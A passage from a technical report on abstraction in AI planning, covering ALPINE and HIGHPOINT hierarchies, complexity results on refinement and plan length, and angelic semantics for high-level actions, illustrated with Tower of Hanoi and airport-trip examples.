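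Knoblock accepted this limit and pointed to HIGHPOINT as a way to address it. He doubted that a program could prove in advance that the ignored conditions are achievable. Such a proof would either assume that the conditions are independent, as ABSTRIPS does, or be as hard in general as the original planning problem. He preferred to record how much each abstraction helps and hinders planning, and to drop those that hinder more than they help. In his tests, a hierarchy could reduce the total search even when the planner sometimes had to return to a higher level.

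### Causal graphs in Fast Downward

*The Fast Downward Planning System* traces causal graphs back to Knoblock's article, where the idea appears without that name. A causal graph has one node per problem variable. The two-disk puzzle has two variables, one for each disk's peg. Each variable combines three of ALPINE's facts, so the cycles among those facts disappear.

An arrow leads from one variable to another if some operator that changes the second has a precondition on the first. The puzzle has a single arrow, from the small disk to the big one. ALPINE's arrows point the opposite way, from effects to preconditions. If an operator changes two variables, as MovePair does, arrows connect them in both directions. Without these arrows, a planner might solve one part of the problem and overlook side effects on another. Knoblock's rule that an operator's effects must share a level serves the same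 purpose.

In these terms, an abstraction is ordered monotonic if no path of arrows leads from a variable it keeps to one it drops. An abstraction of the puzzle can drop the small disk because no arrow leads to it from the big disk.

The graph also helps to identify problems that have the DRP. Every abstract plan has a refinement if the graph contains no cycles, each variable can get from any value to any other, and the problem has no derived facts or contradictory conditions. The original puzzle qualifies, but the version in which the small disk can't move to peg 2 does not, because that disk can no longer reach every peg.

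Many planning problems have causal graphs in which every variable is connected to every other in both directions. ALPINE's method would leave such a problem on one level. Fast Downward instead ignores some preconditions until no cycles remain. Within each group of connected variables, it finds the one whose incoming arrows come from the fewest operators, puts it at the bottom and ignores those arrows. It then repeats this for the rest. In a delivery problem with limited fuel, for example, it ignores the precondition that a truck must be at a location to use up the fuel there.

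Fast Downward can ignore these conditions because it uses the simplified problem only to estimate how far each state is from the goal. It searches the original problem, with every precondition in force. It won the classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition for planners that need not find the shortest plan. But Fast Downward never commits to an abstract plan, so it has no outline for a person to approve before it searches for the detailed plan.

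## How abstraction can make planning exponentially slower

Fast Downward uses its simplified problem only for estimates, whereas a planner that fills in an abstract plan depends on that plan much more. Such a planner's work grows in proportion to the length of the solution if the hierarchy is good, but with a bad hierarchy it may search longer than a planner without abstraction, or return a plan exponentially longer than necessary. Even a hierarchy with both the downward refinement property (DRP) and ordered monotonicity can lead to plans that are exponentially too long.

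### The ideal case

Knoblock's 1991 result, that abstraction can make search linear in the length of the solution, depends on five assumptions. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, list them before extending the analysis to several planners that work in parallel:

1. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution length, so longer problems have more levels.
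2. The plan becomes k times longer at each level, with the same k throughout.
3. All the gaps are the same size.
4. The planner finds the shortest solution, or one that is longer only by a constant factor.
5. The planner backtracks only within a gap. It never has to return to a higher level or redo another gap.

The 32-step example near the start of the report used five levels, each of which doubled the plan's length. Its total search of 279 depends on these assumptions.

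The Tower of Hanoi meets all five assumptions. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on it, the time grew exponentially with solution length without abstraction, but only linearly when the planner used abstraction. The speedup is modest on small puzzles. Bundy and colleagues found that abstraction reduced a planner's search on the three-disk puzzle from 379 nodes to 57 and its time from 38.5 to 11.6 seconds.

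Bäckström and Jonsson question how much this puzzle proves, because its shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. Even a planner that runs in time linear in the number of moves therefore needs time exponential in the number of disks.

The savings shrink quickly if the gaps affect one another. If four gaps of two operators each are independent, with three choices at each step, the planner searches 4 × 3^2 = 36 sequences. If it has to solve all four together, it searches 3^8 = 6,561. Montgomery and Durfee also tried a robot delivery task that violated several of the assumptions. Abstraction still helped, but when they relaxed the assumptions further, it only added overhead.

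### When some abstract plans have no refinement

The fifth assumption fails in any hierarchy that lacks the DRP, because the planner may have to abandon an abstract plan and look for another. Bacchus and Yang built a model to estimate how much extra work this causes. They keep the assumption of equal, independent gaps and treat the possible plans as a tree with n levels. Each plan can be refined with probability p, and if it can, it has B refinements at the next level down. The planner works down the tree and backtracks whenever it reaches a dead end.

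B counts whole plans, unlike b, which is the number of operators that apply in a state. B is usually large because a planner can fill the gaps of one abstract plan in many ways.

If the problem has a solution of length L, the expected work grows as follows, where O(L) means at most proportional to L for large L.

| Probability of refinement | Number of levels grows with L | Fixed number of levels n |
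|---|---|---|
| p below 1/B | O(L) | O(L · b^(L^(1/n))) |
| p equal to 1/B | O(L · log_k L) | O(L · b^(L^(1/n))) |
| p between 1/B and 1 | O(L · (pB)^(log_k L − 1)) | O(L · b^(L^(1/n))) |
| p equal to 1 | O(L) | O(L · b^(L^(1/n))) |

A search without abstraction takes O(b^L).

When p is 1, the hierarchy has the DRP and the model gives Knoblock's linear result. When p is below 1/B, a plan has on average less than one refinement that can itself be refined, so most wrong plans fail within a level or two. The planner tries many wrong plans but does little work on each. Bacchus and Yang found this case of little practical use because B is so large that p seldom falls below 1/B.

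Between the two lies the expensive region, where the work increases by a factor of up to the order of (pB)^(n−1). If each plan has ten refinements, half of all plans can be refined and there are five levels, the factor is

(0.5 × 10)^(5−1) = 5^4 = 625.

The right-hand column of the table hides this factor, because it is a constant when the number of levels is fixed. Bacchus and Yang therefore also give exact formulas. Applied to the 32-step example with B = 10, these give the following expected amounts of search:

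| p | Expected search |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 | about 3,800 |
| 0.3 | about 14,700 |
| 0.5 | about 25,000 |
| 0.7 | about 26,900 |
| 0.9 | about 14,200 |
| 0.99 | about 1,900 |
| 1 | 279 |

At p = 0.5 the exact increase is about 90-fold. The factor of 625 reflects how fast the work can grow as levels are added, and it overstates the increase in this small case. Even a hierarchy that is 99 percent reliable requires about seven times as much work as one with the DRP.

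### Why the middle region is worst

A dead end wastes more computation the longer the planner takes to detect it. Dead ends are common when p is low, but the planner detects them early, and they are rare when p is close to 1. At intermediate values, a large share of the abstract plans are dead ends, and many of them can be refined through several levels before they fail. Plans also grow longer as the planner refines them, so it does the most computation on a dead end just before the plan fails.

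Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, described this region as a phase boundary in which abstraction brings no benefit. But under the formulas in their later article, the work in this middle region is still polynomial in L if the number of levels can grow. With pB = 5 and k = 2, it grows roughly as L^3.3, which is far better than b^L on long problems. On the problems that planners of the time could solve, the constant factors often mattered more than the growth rate.

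However, the formulas do not apply the model's assumptions consistently. In the model, whether one plan can be refined is independent of whether any other plan can. If p is 0.5, the chance that all ten refinements of a plan fail at the next step is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. A plan that could be refined once would therefore almost never be a dead end, and the planner would detect nearly every dead end on its first attempt to refine it. But the formula for the amount of search spent on a dead end assumes an even chance of getting past that first attempt. Correcting this probability reduces the expected search at p = 0.5 from about 25,000 to about 550.

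The higher figure is more realistic when refinements fail for the same reason. In the manufacturing domain, for example, the planner can shape and drill an unpaintable object in many ways, but every one fails at the painting step. Such dead ends are common and slow to detect, which matches the formula's assumptions.

Problems with no solution can require even more search. If very few plans can be refined (p below 1/(Bk), or 0.05 in the example), the planner quickly finds that nothing works. At p = 0.5, the formula gives a search size of about 100,000 to rule out every plan, four times that for a solvable problem.

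### HIGHPOINT

Under this model, a designer can improve a hierarchy by merging levels when few plans survive the step from one to the next, and by ordering the remaining levels so that failures come early. Suppose that restoring one condition eliminates 80 percent of the abstract plans and restoring another eliminates 10 percent. If the planner restores the stricter condition first, only 20 plans in 100 need further work. In the opposite order, it refines 90 plans and then discards 72 of them. Bacchus and Yang show that, for a given set of probabilities, a hierarchy in which p rises towards the bottom usually needs less search than one in which it falls.

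HIGHPOINT, their program, applies both ideas to the hierarchies that ALPINE builds. ALPINE's constraints often leave the order of some groups of facts open, and HIGHPOINT uses estimates of p to settle it:

1. It takes two groups of facts and generates random pairs of operators that could follow each other in a plan at the higher level.
2. For each pair, it asks the planner ABTWEAK to fill the gap that appears when the facts of the lower group are restored. ABTWEAK has a fixed time limit.
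3. The share of gaps that ABTWEAK fills is the estimate of p for placing one group above the other.
4. If no permitted order of the two groups reaches a chosen threshold, HIGHPOINT merges them into one level. It then orders the remaining groups so that p rises towards the bottom as far as the constraints allow.

In a domain where a robot moves boxes between rooms, the abstract plan specifies the route and ignores whether the doors are open. To fill each sampled gap, the planner only has to open the next door, so the estimate of p is close to the proportion of doors that can be opened. ALPINE uses only the operator descriptions, which are the same however many doors can be opened.

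Bacchus and Yang compared the two programs on sets of problems with solutions of equal length. ABTWEAK was almost twice as fast with HIGHPOINT's hierarchy in the robot domain. It was more than three times as fast in the computer domain, where most devices were out of reach of a power outlet, and about four times as fast in a domain where cargo travels by air. HIGHPOINT takes much longer to build a hierarchy, but the faster planning made up for this after a number of problems, and HIGHPOINT's advantage grew with solution length.

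The cargo result is poor evidence for abstraction, because the fourfold gain came from planning without a hierarchy. Cargo often had to change terminals at an airport on the way, and only a few airports allowed this. HIGHPOINT therefore merged the condition about airports with the one about terminals. These were the only two conditions that operators could change, so merging them left no hierarchy.

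Merging levels can help even though the model predicts that more levels are better on long problems. Bacchus and Yang explain that the factor (pB)^(n−1) grows with every level and can outweigh this benefit on problems of practical size. They chose domains in which they could vary the refinement probability, so the tests show that HIGHPOINT responds well when p is low but provide little evidence of how often p is low in other domains.

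### Two hierarchies with very different plans

Raising p to 1 removes backtracking between levels, but the planner can still go badly wrong. Bäckström and Jonsson proved this in 1995 with a family of artificial problems. A problem of size n, where n is even, has the facts f0, f1 and so on up to f(n−1). All of them are false at the start, and the goal is to make the last two true. Each fact has one operator that sets it to true and one that clears it to false. Both operators for a fact have the same preconditions:

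| Fact to set or clear | Preconditions |
|---|---|
| f0 or f1 | none |
| f2 | f0 and f1 are both true |
| f3 | f0 and f1 are both false |
| f4 | f2 and f3 are both true |
| f5 | f2 and f3 are both false |

The pattern continues, with the even-numbered fact in each pair requiring the previous pair to be true and the odd-numbered fact requiring it to be false.

For n = 4, the goal is to have f2 and f3 true. The shortest plan sets f3 first, while f0 and f1 are still false:

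1. Set f3.
2. Set f1.
3. Set f0.
4. Set f2.

A hierarchy with f3 at the top, then f2, f1 and f0, leads the planner to this solution. If f2 is above f3 instead, the planner first plans to set f2 and only then adds a step that sets f3. It keeps the two steps in that order when it restores the other facts. Setting f2 requires f0 and f1 to be true, and setting f3 afterwards requires them to be false again:

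1. Set f0.
2. Set f1.
3. Set f2.
4. Clear f0.
5. Clear f1.
6. Set f3.

Two extra steps matter little, but the same thing happens at every level of a larger problem. For n = 6, the bad hierarchy makes the planner set f4 before f5, so it must set f2 and f3 and later clear both. Setting the pair requires f0 and f1 to be true and then false, and so does clearing it. Setting f2 and f3 takes six steps, clearing them takes six more, and the two goals take one each, for a total of 14 steps.

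In general, if the plan for size n has Lₙ steps, the good hierarchy gives

Lₙ = 2 + Lₙ₋₂, which makes Lₙ = n.

The bad hierarchy needs the smaller plan twice, once to set the supporting facts and once to clear them:

Lₙ = 2 + 2Lₙ₋₂, which makes Lₙ = 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2.

| n | Good hierarchy | Bad hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| 6 | 6 steps | 14 steps |
| 10 | 10 steps | 62 steps |
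| 20 | 20 steps | 2,046 steps |
| 40 | 40 steps | 2,097,150 steps |

The planner also needs exponential time with the bad hierarchy, since it has to produce all these steps. It finds the shortest way to fill each gap, so the extra length comes entirely from the order of the levels.

Both hierarchies have the DRP and are ordered monotonic. Clearing f0 and f1 doesn't violate ordered monotonicity, because the planner introduces those facts below f2 and f3, and they don't appear in the abstract plan. Knoblock's fourth assumption, that the solution is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one, is the one that fails.

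A person reviewing the outline for n = 20, with only the two goals included, would see either "set f19, set f18" or "set f18, set f19". Both outlines are correct at that level and equally short, but the planner turns one into 20 steps and the other into 2,046.

### Why ALPINE and HIGHPOINT can't tell them apart

In ALPINE's graph for this family, f3 and f2 both have arrows to f1 and f0, but no arrow connects f3 with f2. The constraints place each pair above the previous one but leave the order within each pair open. For n = 20 there are ten pairs, so the constraints permit 2^10 = 1,024 hierarchies, and ALPINE may return any of them, including the worst.

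HIGHPOINT also has no basis for choosing among the permitted orders. It checks for gaps that the planner can't fill, and here the planner can fill them all, so the estimate of p is 1 for every permitted order.

Knoblock objected that ALPINE, as implemented, also merges neighbouring levels that contain no goal facts. In this family, the merging puts everything except the two goal facts on a single level, so the planner no longer has to fix the order of the lower pairs one level at a time. Knoblock considered this the right behaviour.

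Bäckström and Jonsson answered that the problem returns if every fact is part of the goal. Each level then contains a goal fact, so the merging rule never applies and their proofs still hold. The rule therefore fixes the original example but not the general weakness. It also gives up most of the abstraction, since the planner must solve for n − 2 facts together by ordinary search.

### Choosing the best order is NP-hard

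Bäckström and Jonsson proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient rule for ordering the levels can always pick an order that allows the shortest plan. Their proof turns a known hard problem, Minimum Cover, into a choice between two hierarchies. Minimum Cover is the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets from a collection is enough to include every element.

Suppose a planner can reach its goal by two routes. The first requires every fact on a list to be true, and each operator makes a set of those facts true at once. The minimum number of preparatory steps for this route is therefore the smallest number of sets that together cover the list. The second route always needs seven preparatory steps. Both routes then need one final step, so the second takes eight steps, while the first takes five if four sets can cover the list.

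ALPINE puts the goal at the top level and must then place the facts for one route above those for the other, though its constraints allow either order. The middle level includes the preparation for the route whose facts are higher, while the other route still appears to take a single step. The planner therefore commits to the other route, whose preparation is hidden.

To get the shorter plan, ALPINE would have to hide the preparation for whichever route is shorter. Identifying that route requires determining whether six or fewer sets cover the list. (The construction allows only covers with an even number of sets, which rules out a tie at seven.) A program that always chose the right order efficiently could therefore also solve Minimum Cover efficiently.

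Unless P = NP, no efficient method of ordering ALPINE's levels can guarantee a plan within any constant factor of the shortest. Knoblock's analysis requires this guarantee when it relaxes the fourth assumption. Under a somewhat stronger complexity assumption, no efficient method can guarantee even a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of facts.

These are worst-case results, so there may still be rules that work well in most practical domains, and Bäckström and Jonsson still regard ALPINE and HIGHPOINT as useful in many cases. The family with the doubling plans is also artificial, though they argue that it is no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi, which is used for much of the case for abstraction.

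### An ordinary planner with a simple heuristic

A planner without a hierarchy can avoid this problem. If it searches for the shortest plan, it will return one with n steps, although the search may still take exponential time. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that SNLP, a planner that works with partially ordered plans, solves the whole family in polynomial time if it uses a heuristic that prefers existing steps over new ones to make a condition true.

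The four-fact problem shows why this works. Setting f3 requires f0 and f1 to be false, which they already are at the start. SNLP treats the initial state as a step already in the plan, so it relies on that state instead of adding operators that clear the two facts. This forces it to put "set f3" before the steps that set f0 and f1, which is the order in the shortest plan. The bad hierarchy rules out this order before the planner considers f0 and f1.

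ABTWEAK also uses partially ordered plans, and it seems to handle this family correctly too. But Bäckström and Jonsson doubt that such planners are fundamentally safer, and they expect the limit on approximation to apply to these planners as well.

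## Angelic semantics for high-level actions

An abstract step such as "set f18" gives a planner no information about the steps that refinement will add around it. This is how the bad hierarchies caused planners to produce exponentially long plans. In *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007) proposed describing each abstract step by the states it can lead to. Their abstract steps are high-level actions, and several different sequences of basic actions can carry out each one. The designer lists the possible refinements, as in a hierarchical task network.

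"Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions" argued that a planner needs correct descriptions of what high-level actions do, and that little had been written about this. An ordinary operator has one result in each state, so an add list and a delete list describe it completely. But a high-level action such as "go to the airport" has a different result for each way of getting there.

### Reachable sets

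The lecture slides *Automated Planning* use the example of a trip from home to San Francisco airport. Suppose the traveller has $40 and a car, and the designer lists two refinements of GoToAirport:

- Drive to the airport car park and take the shuttle. This costs $10 and leaves the car at the airport.
- Take a taxi. This costs $40 and leaves the car at home.

A state consists of the traveller's location, the cash left and the car's location. The trip starts in (home, $40, home). The reachable set of a high-level action contains every state that the action can end in, over all its refinements:

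REACH(start, GoToAirport) = {(airport, $30, airport), (airport, $0, home)}

For a sequence of two actions, the second action starts from each state that the first can end in:

REACH(s, [h₁, h₂]) = the union of REACH(s′, h₂) over all s′ in REACH(s, h₁)

Suppose the next action is CheckBag, a basic action with a $20 fee. A traveller who drove has enough money left to pay it, but one who took the taxi doesn't. The reachable set of GoToAirport followed by CheckBag therefore contains a single state, in which the bag is checked in, $10 is left and the car is at the airport.

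A high-level plan is a solution if its reachable set contains a goal state. If the goal is to have the bag checked in, this two-step plan is a solution, although it reaches the goal only if the agent drives.

### Why the refinement properties follow

With this definition, the upward and downward properties hold automatically.

To see why the downward property holds, suppose the reachable set of a high-level plan contains a goal state g. By definition, some sequence of basic actions refines the plan and ends in g. Producing that sequence starts with replacing one high-level action with one of its listed refinements. The resulting plan can still end in g, so it is also a solution. The same argument applies to each later replacement, until only basic actions remain. The planner may still try a wrong replacement, such as the taxi, but it never has to abandon the high-level plan.

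For the upward property, suppose a sequence of basic actions reaches the goal and refines some high-level plan. The state it ends in belongs to that plan's reachable set, so the high-level plan is a solution, as is every intermediate plan in the refinement.

Under angelic semantics, a high-level plan counts as a solution only if it has a working refinement, whereas the abstract plans of Bacchus and Yang can count as solutions without one. In the puzzle where the small disk can't reach peg 2, for example, a high-level version of MoveBig 1 to 3 that first moves the small disk out of the way would have an empty reachable set, so the planner would reject it.

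The difficulty now lies in working out the reachable sets rather than in the domain. The upward property also covers only the plans that the hierarchy can produce.

### Optimistic and pessimistic descriptions

An exact reachable set may be enormous, and finding it may require solving the planning problem. Marthi and colleagues therefore approximate it with an optimistic description, which gives a superset of the reachable states, and a pessimistic description, which gives a subset.

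They write these descriptions in a notation like that of STRIPS, extended with effects that an action may or may not have. An optimistic description of GoToAirport could list one certain effect, that the traveller is at the airport, and two possible ones: the trip uses up all the cash instead of $10, and the car moves to the airport. Each possible effect doubles the number of states, so ten of them would cover 1,024 states in one short description. But the notation treats the possible effects as independent of each other, which here adds two states that no refinement reaches:

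| State after GoToAirport | Optimistic set | Exact set | Pessimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 left, car at the airport | Yes | Yes | No |
| $30 left, car at home | Yes | No | No |
| $0 left, car at the airport | Yes | No | No |
| $0 left, car at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pessimistic set in this example includes only the result of the taxi ride. Adding the result of driving would make the set more informative, and it would still be correct.

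The descriptions also work for sequences. If the planner starts from states that are all reachable and applies a pessimistic description to each, every state it gets is reachable as well. If it starts from a set that includes all the reachable states and applies an optimistic description, the new set can't miss any. The planner can therefore chain the descriptions through a plan of any length and draw two conclusions:

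- If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some refinement succeeds. That state is reachable, which means that some refinement ends in it.
- If the optimistic set contains no goal state, no refinement succeeds. Every refinement ends somewhere in the optimistic set, so none can end in a goal state.

When the optimistic set contains a goal state and the pessimistic set doesn't, the planner has to look at the refinements. Four possible goals for the traveller with $40 show all the cases:

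| Goal | Pessimistic set | Optimistic set | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the airport | Meets the goal | Meets the goal | Commits to the plan |
| Be there with at least $35 | Misses it | Misses it | Rejects the plan |
| Be there with at least $20 | Misses it | Meets it | Refines the plan and finds that driving works |
| Be there with at least $20 and the car at home | Misses it | Meets it | Refines the plan and finds that nothing works |

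The last goal looks possible only because the optimistic set includes a state that no refinement reaches. For the third goal, a planner that relied on the pessimistic test alone would overlook a plan that works.

### The search algorithm

Angelic search starts from one high-level action, usually called Act, which covers everything the hierarchy allows. The planner keeps a queue of plans and examines the one at the front:

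1. If the plan's optimistic set misses the goal, the planner discards the plan.
2. If the plan contains only basic actions, the planner returns it. The reachable set of such a plan is exact, so having passed the first test is proof that it works.
3. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the planner commits to this plan and abandons the rest of the queue.
4. Otherwise, the planner picks a high-level action in the plan, replaces it with each of its refinements in turn and puts the resulting plans at the back of the queue.

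Before committing to a plan, the planner also checks that it makes progress beyond the one it started from. Some high-level actions have refinements that include the same action, so without this check the planner could keep committing to the same plan forever.

After committing to a plan, the planner chooses one goal state from the pessimistic set and works backwards. It looks for a state that the earlier actions are sure to reach and from which the last action is sure to reach the chosen goal state. The last action then becomes a small planning problem with a fixed start and end. The planner repeats this for each earlier action in turn.

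Suppose the traveller has $60 and wants the bag checked in. Under the pessimistic description, which includes only the taxi, the traveller has $20 after the trip and nothing after the fee. That state meets the goal, so the planner commits to GoToAirport followed by CheckBag without examining either way of travelling. Working backwards, it fixes the state between the two actions as (airport, $20, home). When it refines GoToAirport, only the taxi leads to that state. This rules out driving, which would have left the traveller with $30 at the end.

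Fixing the complete state between neighbouring actions makes the subproblems independent, so the solution to one can't invalidate the solution to another. But it also excludes every refinement that passes through a different state there, including lower-cost ones.

Marthi and colleagues describe their algorithm as sound and complete, which means that every plan it returns works and that it finds a plan whenever the hierarchy contains one.

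### Adding costs

*Angelic Hierarchical Planning* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2008) added costs, so that a planner can also prove that a high-level plan is or isn't optimal. An optimistic description includes a lower bound on the cost of reaching each state, and a pessimistic description includes an upper bound.

Suppose the bounds for GoToAirport are $10 and $40 for the traveller with $60. With the bag fee, the two-step plan costs between $30 and $60. If sending the bag by courier costs at least $70, the planner can discard that option without refining it. If the courier costs at least $45, the bounds overlap and the planner must refine one of the plans. It starts with the plan that has the lowest lower bound, finds that driving costs exactly $30 in total, and discards the courier.

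Their algorithm, Angelic Hierarchical A\* (AHA\*), applies this principle to a whole hierarchy. It is named after A\*, a standard search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell compare AHA\* and another angelic planner, AHSS, with ordinary A\* on a navigation problem called "nav switch". They count the plans each method evaluates as the board grows, and attribute the angelic planners' significant speedups to their ability to discard or commit to high-level plans without refining them further.

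A second algorithm from 2008 is for agents that must act before they have a complete plan. The agent looks a limited number of steps ahead, chooses an action, carries it out and looks ahead again. High-level plans have far fewer steps, so the agent can look much further into the future with the same computation. Wolfe and colleagues give the example that an agent does better to consider the possible results of taking out the trash first than those of moving joint 3 to angle 2.71 first.

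SAHTN, a robot planner that lacked angelic descriptions, planned room-cleaning tasks for the PR2, a robot with a wheeled base and arms. It considered high-level and low-level choices together, because choosing the high-level plan first can fail. For example, a robot may have to put a cookbook on a shelf and fetch a remote control from the same shelf. If the high-level planner schedules the book first, the book may block the remote. Willow Garage (2009), the company that built the PR2, showed the benefit of planning both levels together in a task with several bottles. The robot put each bottle down near the next one it had to pick up, which saved it a drive.

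SAHTN had to refine a high-level plan all the way down to motor commands to determine its feasibility and cost, which made it prohibitively slow for tasks with more than about five objects. The SAHTN paper describes plans to add angelic descriptions that would rule out bad task orders and impossible grasps early. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* combines the two approaches in DASH-A\*, which he reports can find the best plan in a hierarchy exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

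### Admissible abstractions for robot motion

The best plan in a hierarchy may not be the best plan overall. If a $5 bus to the airport is cheaper than driving but the designer didn't list it, AHA\* can prove only that driving is the cheapest listed option. In *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) call this weaker guarantee hierarchical optimality and ask what conditions an abstraction must meet to guarantee that no better plan exists.

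They treat a high-level action as a set of basic plans and require two things:

- Every basic plan in the set must also belong to one of the action's refinements, so that refining the action never loses a plan.
- The cost bounds must be correct. The lower bound may never exceed the cost of the cheapest basic plan, and the upper bound may never fall below it.

If GoToAirport means any way of reaching the airport, leaving out the bus violates the first requirement. An abstraction that meets both requirements is admissible. Vega-Brown and Roy prove that, with an admissible abstraction, their version of AHA\* returns an optimal sequence of basic actions if a feasible plan exists and every action's lower bound on cost is above zero. For a robot that moves through continuous space, the basic actions are movements to randomly sampled positions, so the result approaches the best possible path only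 as the number of samples grows.

In their navigation example, a designer divides the floor into overlapping regions. A high-level action contains every path that stays inside one region until it ends in a neighbouring one. Every path through the building crosses some sequence of regions, so refinement loses no paths. The straight-line distance between two overlaps gives a lower bound on the cost of crossing a region. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, geometry also gives an upper bound. Clutter weakens the upper bound, which may be infinite if an obstacle cuts the region in two. The planner then can't commit to crossing the region until it has examined the actual paths.

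A harder example adds doors that open only when the robot presses the right switches. With six doors, the switches can be pressed in 720 orders, and each door doubles the number of states the planner may have to consider. The planner quickly gets a lower bound on route length by computing the shortest network that links all the switches, since no route that visits them all can be shorter. Vega-Brown and Roy report near-optimal plans for problems with 10^13 states, without a separate planner for the order of the switches.

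The requirement of a positive lower bound can fail in continuous space, because the lower bound on moving between two touching regions can be zero. A planner that always refines the plan with the lowest bound could then add trips back and forth forever. In an awkwardly shaped space, the only workable path may have to leave a region and come back, so the planner should not forbid every plan that does this. A modified version of the algorithm sets such plans aside and reconsiders them once refinement has shown that the return trip makes progress.

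### Angelic and demonic choice

"Angelic" means that the agent chooses which refinement to carry out. A reachable set contains several possible states, but the agent can pick a refinement that serves its goal, so one good state in the set is enough. With demonic choice, the agent has to assume that the worst available refinement may happen, so every state in the set must be acceptable.

Research on uncertain environments has a similar contrast. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) calls a plan optimistic if at least one possible course of events leads to the goal. A secure plan, also known as a conformant plan, must reach the goal from every permitted starting state and under every possible outcome of its actions, and each action must be executable when its turn comes. Smith and Weld's *Conformant Graphplan* describes a planner for conformant plans that assumes the agent can't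 observe which state it is in.

An optimistic plan reaches the goal under at least one outcome of uncertain events, but it can fail because the agent doesn't control which outcome occurs. A high-level plan also needs only one goal state in its reachable set, but it doesn't have this weakness because the agent chooses which refinement to use.

Many real tasks include both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the traveller can choose a taxi, but traffic determines whether it costs $30 or $50. If the designer lists both fares as reachable results, the planner will treat the fare as the traveller's choice and may commit to the taxi even though $40 won't cover the higher fare. The correct test is whether some way of travelling works regardless of traffic.

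When a reviewer approves a high-level plan, the planner still chooses the refinement. That choice is angelic with respect to the stated goal, which may omit things the reviewer wants. If the goal mentions only the bag but the reviewer also needs the car to stay at home, the planner could choose the refinement that is worst for the reviewer.

The same descriptions can support a demonic test, which checks whether every refinement ends in a state the reviewer accepts. The test passes if every state in the optimistic set is acceptable and fails if the pessimistic set contains an unacceptable state. For GoToAirport, the optimistic set includes states with the car at the airport, so a reviewer who needs the car at home can't rely on the high-level plan.

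In addition to final states, a demonic test must check that every action along the way can be carried out, as the definition of a secure plan does. A refinement that gets stuck has no final state, so a test of final states alone would miss it. For the traveller with $40, the reachable set of GoToAirport followed by CheckBag contains only the state in which the bag is checked in. A reviewer who cares only about the bag would accept that, but someone who followed the plan by taking the taxi would be unable to pay the fee. Under angelic choice this does no harm, because the planner avoids the taxi.

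Reachable sets also omit intermediate states. The three-move and four-move solutions of the two-disk puzzle end in the same state, so a reachable set can't show whether the small disk visited peg 3 early. Vega-Brown and Roy's navigation actions do restrict the route, because by definition the path must stay inside a given region. A reviewer who approves such an action knows the robot will stay in that region throughout.

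### The burden of writing correct descriptions

All these guarantees depend on the descriptions, which can easily be correct but useless. For example, an optimistic set that contains every state and a pessimistic set that contains none are always correct, but with them the planner can never reject a high-level plan or commit to one, so it has to refine everything down to basic actions.

More informative descriptions are harder to get right, and errors in pessimistic and optimistic descriptions have different consequences. Suppose the taxi fare rises to $50 after the designer has written the pessimistic description. If a traveller has $40 and only wants to reach the airport, the planner will commit to the taxi, which fails even though driving would work. If the designer forgets driving in the optimistic description, the planner will wrongly report that no plan exists for a traveller who needs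 to arrive with $20, and there will be no failed action to reveal the mistake.

A designer can check a high-level action's descriptions against those of its immediate refinements. The optimistic set must contain everything in the optimistic sets of all the refinements, and every state in the pessimistic set must appear in the pessimistic set of at least one refinement. Passing both checks at every level proves the descriptions correct if the basic actions' descriptions are correct and no action can refine into a sequence that includes itself. With recursive actions, the pessimistic check can be circular. For example, an action whose only refinement is itself would pass with any pessimistic description, although it never leads to a basic action.

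Computing the descriptions exactly often does not help. According to Vega-Brown and Roy, finding the lowest cost of a high-level action is itself an optimisation problem that may be no easier than the original planning problem. Their geometric bounds work because distance gives useful information about the cost of a path, but a task such as "repair the database" has no equally convenient measure.

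Other hierarchical planners also depend heavily on the designer. *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* points out that the designer of a hierarchical task network often has to build search guidance into the decompositions because good general heuristics are lacking. This is a substantial burden and can make the domain model brittle or error-prone. Angelic descriptions can provide some of that guidance instead, but the designer has to write them too.

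*Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* instead starts from a detailed model and derives an abstract one by removing facts or the arguments of actions. If the airport example left out the amount of cash, the action CheckBag would succeed or fail depending on how the traveller got there. The abstract state would no longer be enough to predict the next action's effect, so the model would lose the Markov property. The paper identifies conditions under which an abstraction keeps this property and uses angelic choice to express effects that depend on the missing detail.

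## Conditions and effects shared by every refinement

The two refinements of GoToAirport leave the car in different places, but both get the traveller to the airport, so a reviewer can rely on the traveller arriving whichever one is used. Several lines of research derive such shared conditions and effects from the refinements, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand and risk getting them wrong.

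### Summary information

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, attach "summary information" to each abstract task. It lists every condition that the task could require or bring about under any of its refinements. A condition is labelled "must" if it applies to every successful execution and "may" if it applies to at least one. There are three kinds:

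- A summary precondition has to hold beforehand, because no earlier step inside the task achieves it.
- A summary incondition has to hold at some point during the task.
- A summary postcondition holds when the task ends, because no later step inside the task undoes it.

A second label gives the timing, such as whether an incondition holds throughout the task or only for part of it.

The inconditions cover intermediate states, which reachable sets do not. If an abstract task can move the small disk from peg 1 to peg 2 either directly or via peg 3, its summary information includes SmallOn(3) as a "may" incondition. A reviewer who wants to keep the small disk off peg 3 can therefore see the risk without reading the refinements.

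#### Computing the labels

The algorithm starts with the basic actions, whose conditions are all "must", and works up the hierarchy. If a task is a choice between alternatives, a condition stays "must" only if it is "must" in all of them. If all of a task's subtasks have to happen, the algorithm checks how they affect one another. A precondition disappears from the summary if an earlier subtask is certain to achieve it, and it usually becomes "may" if an earlier subtask might achieve it.

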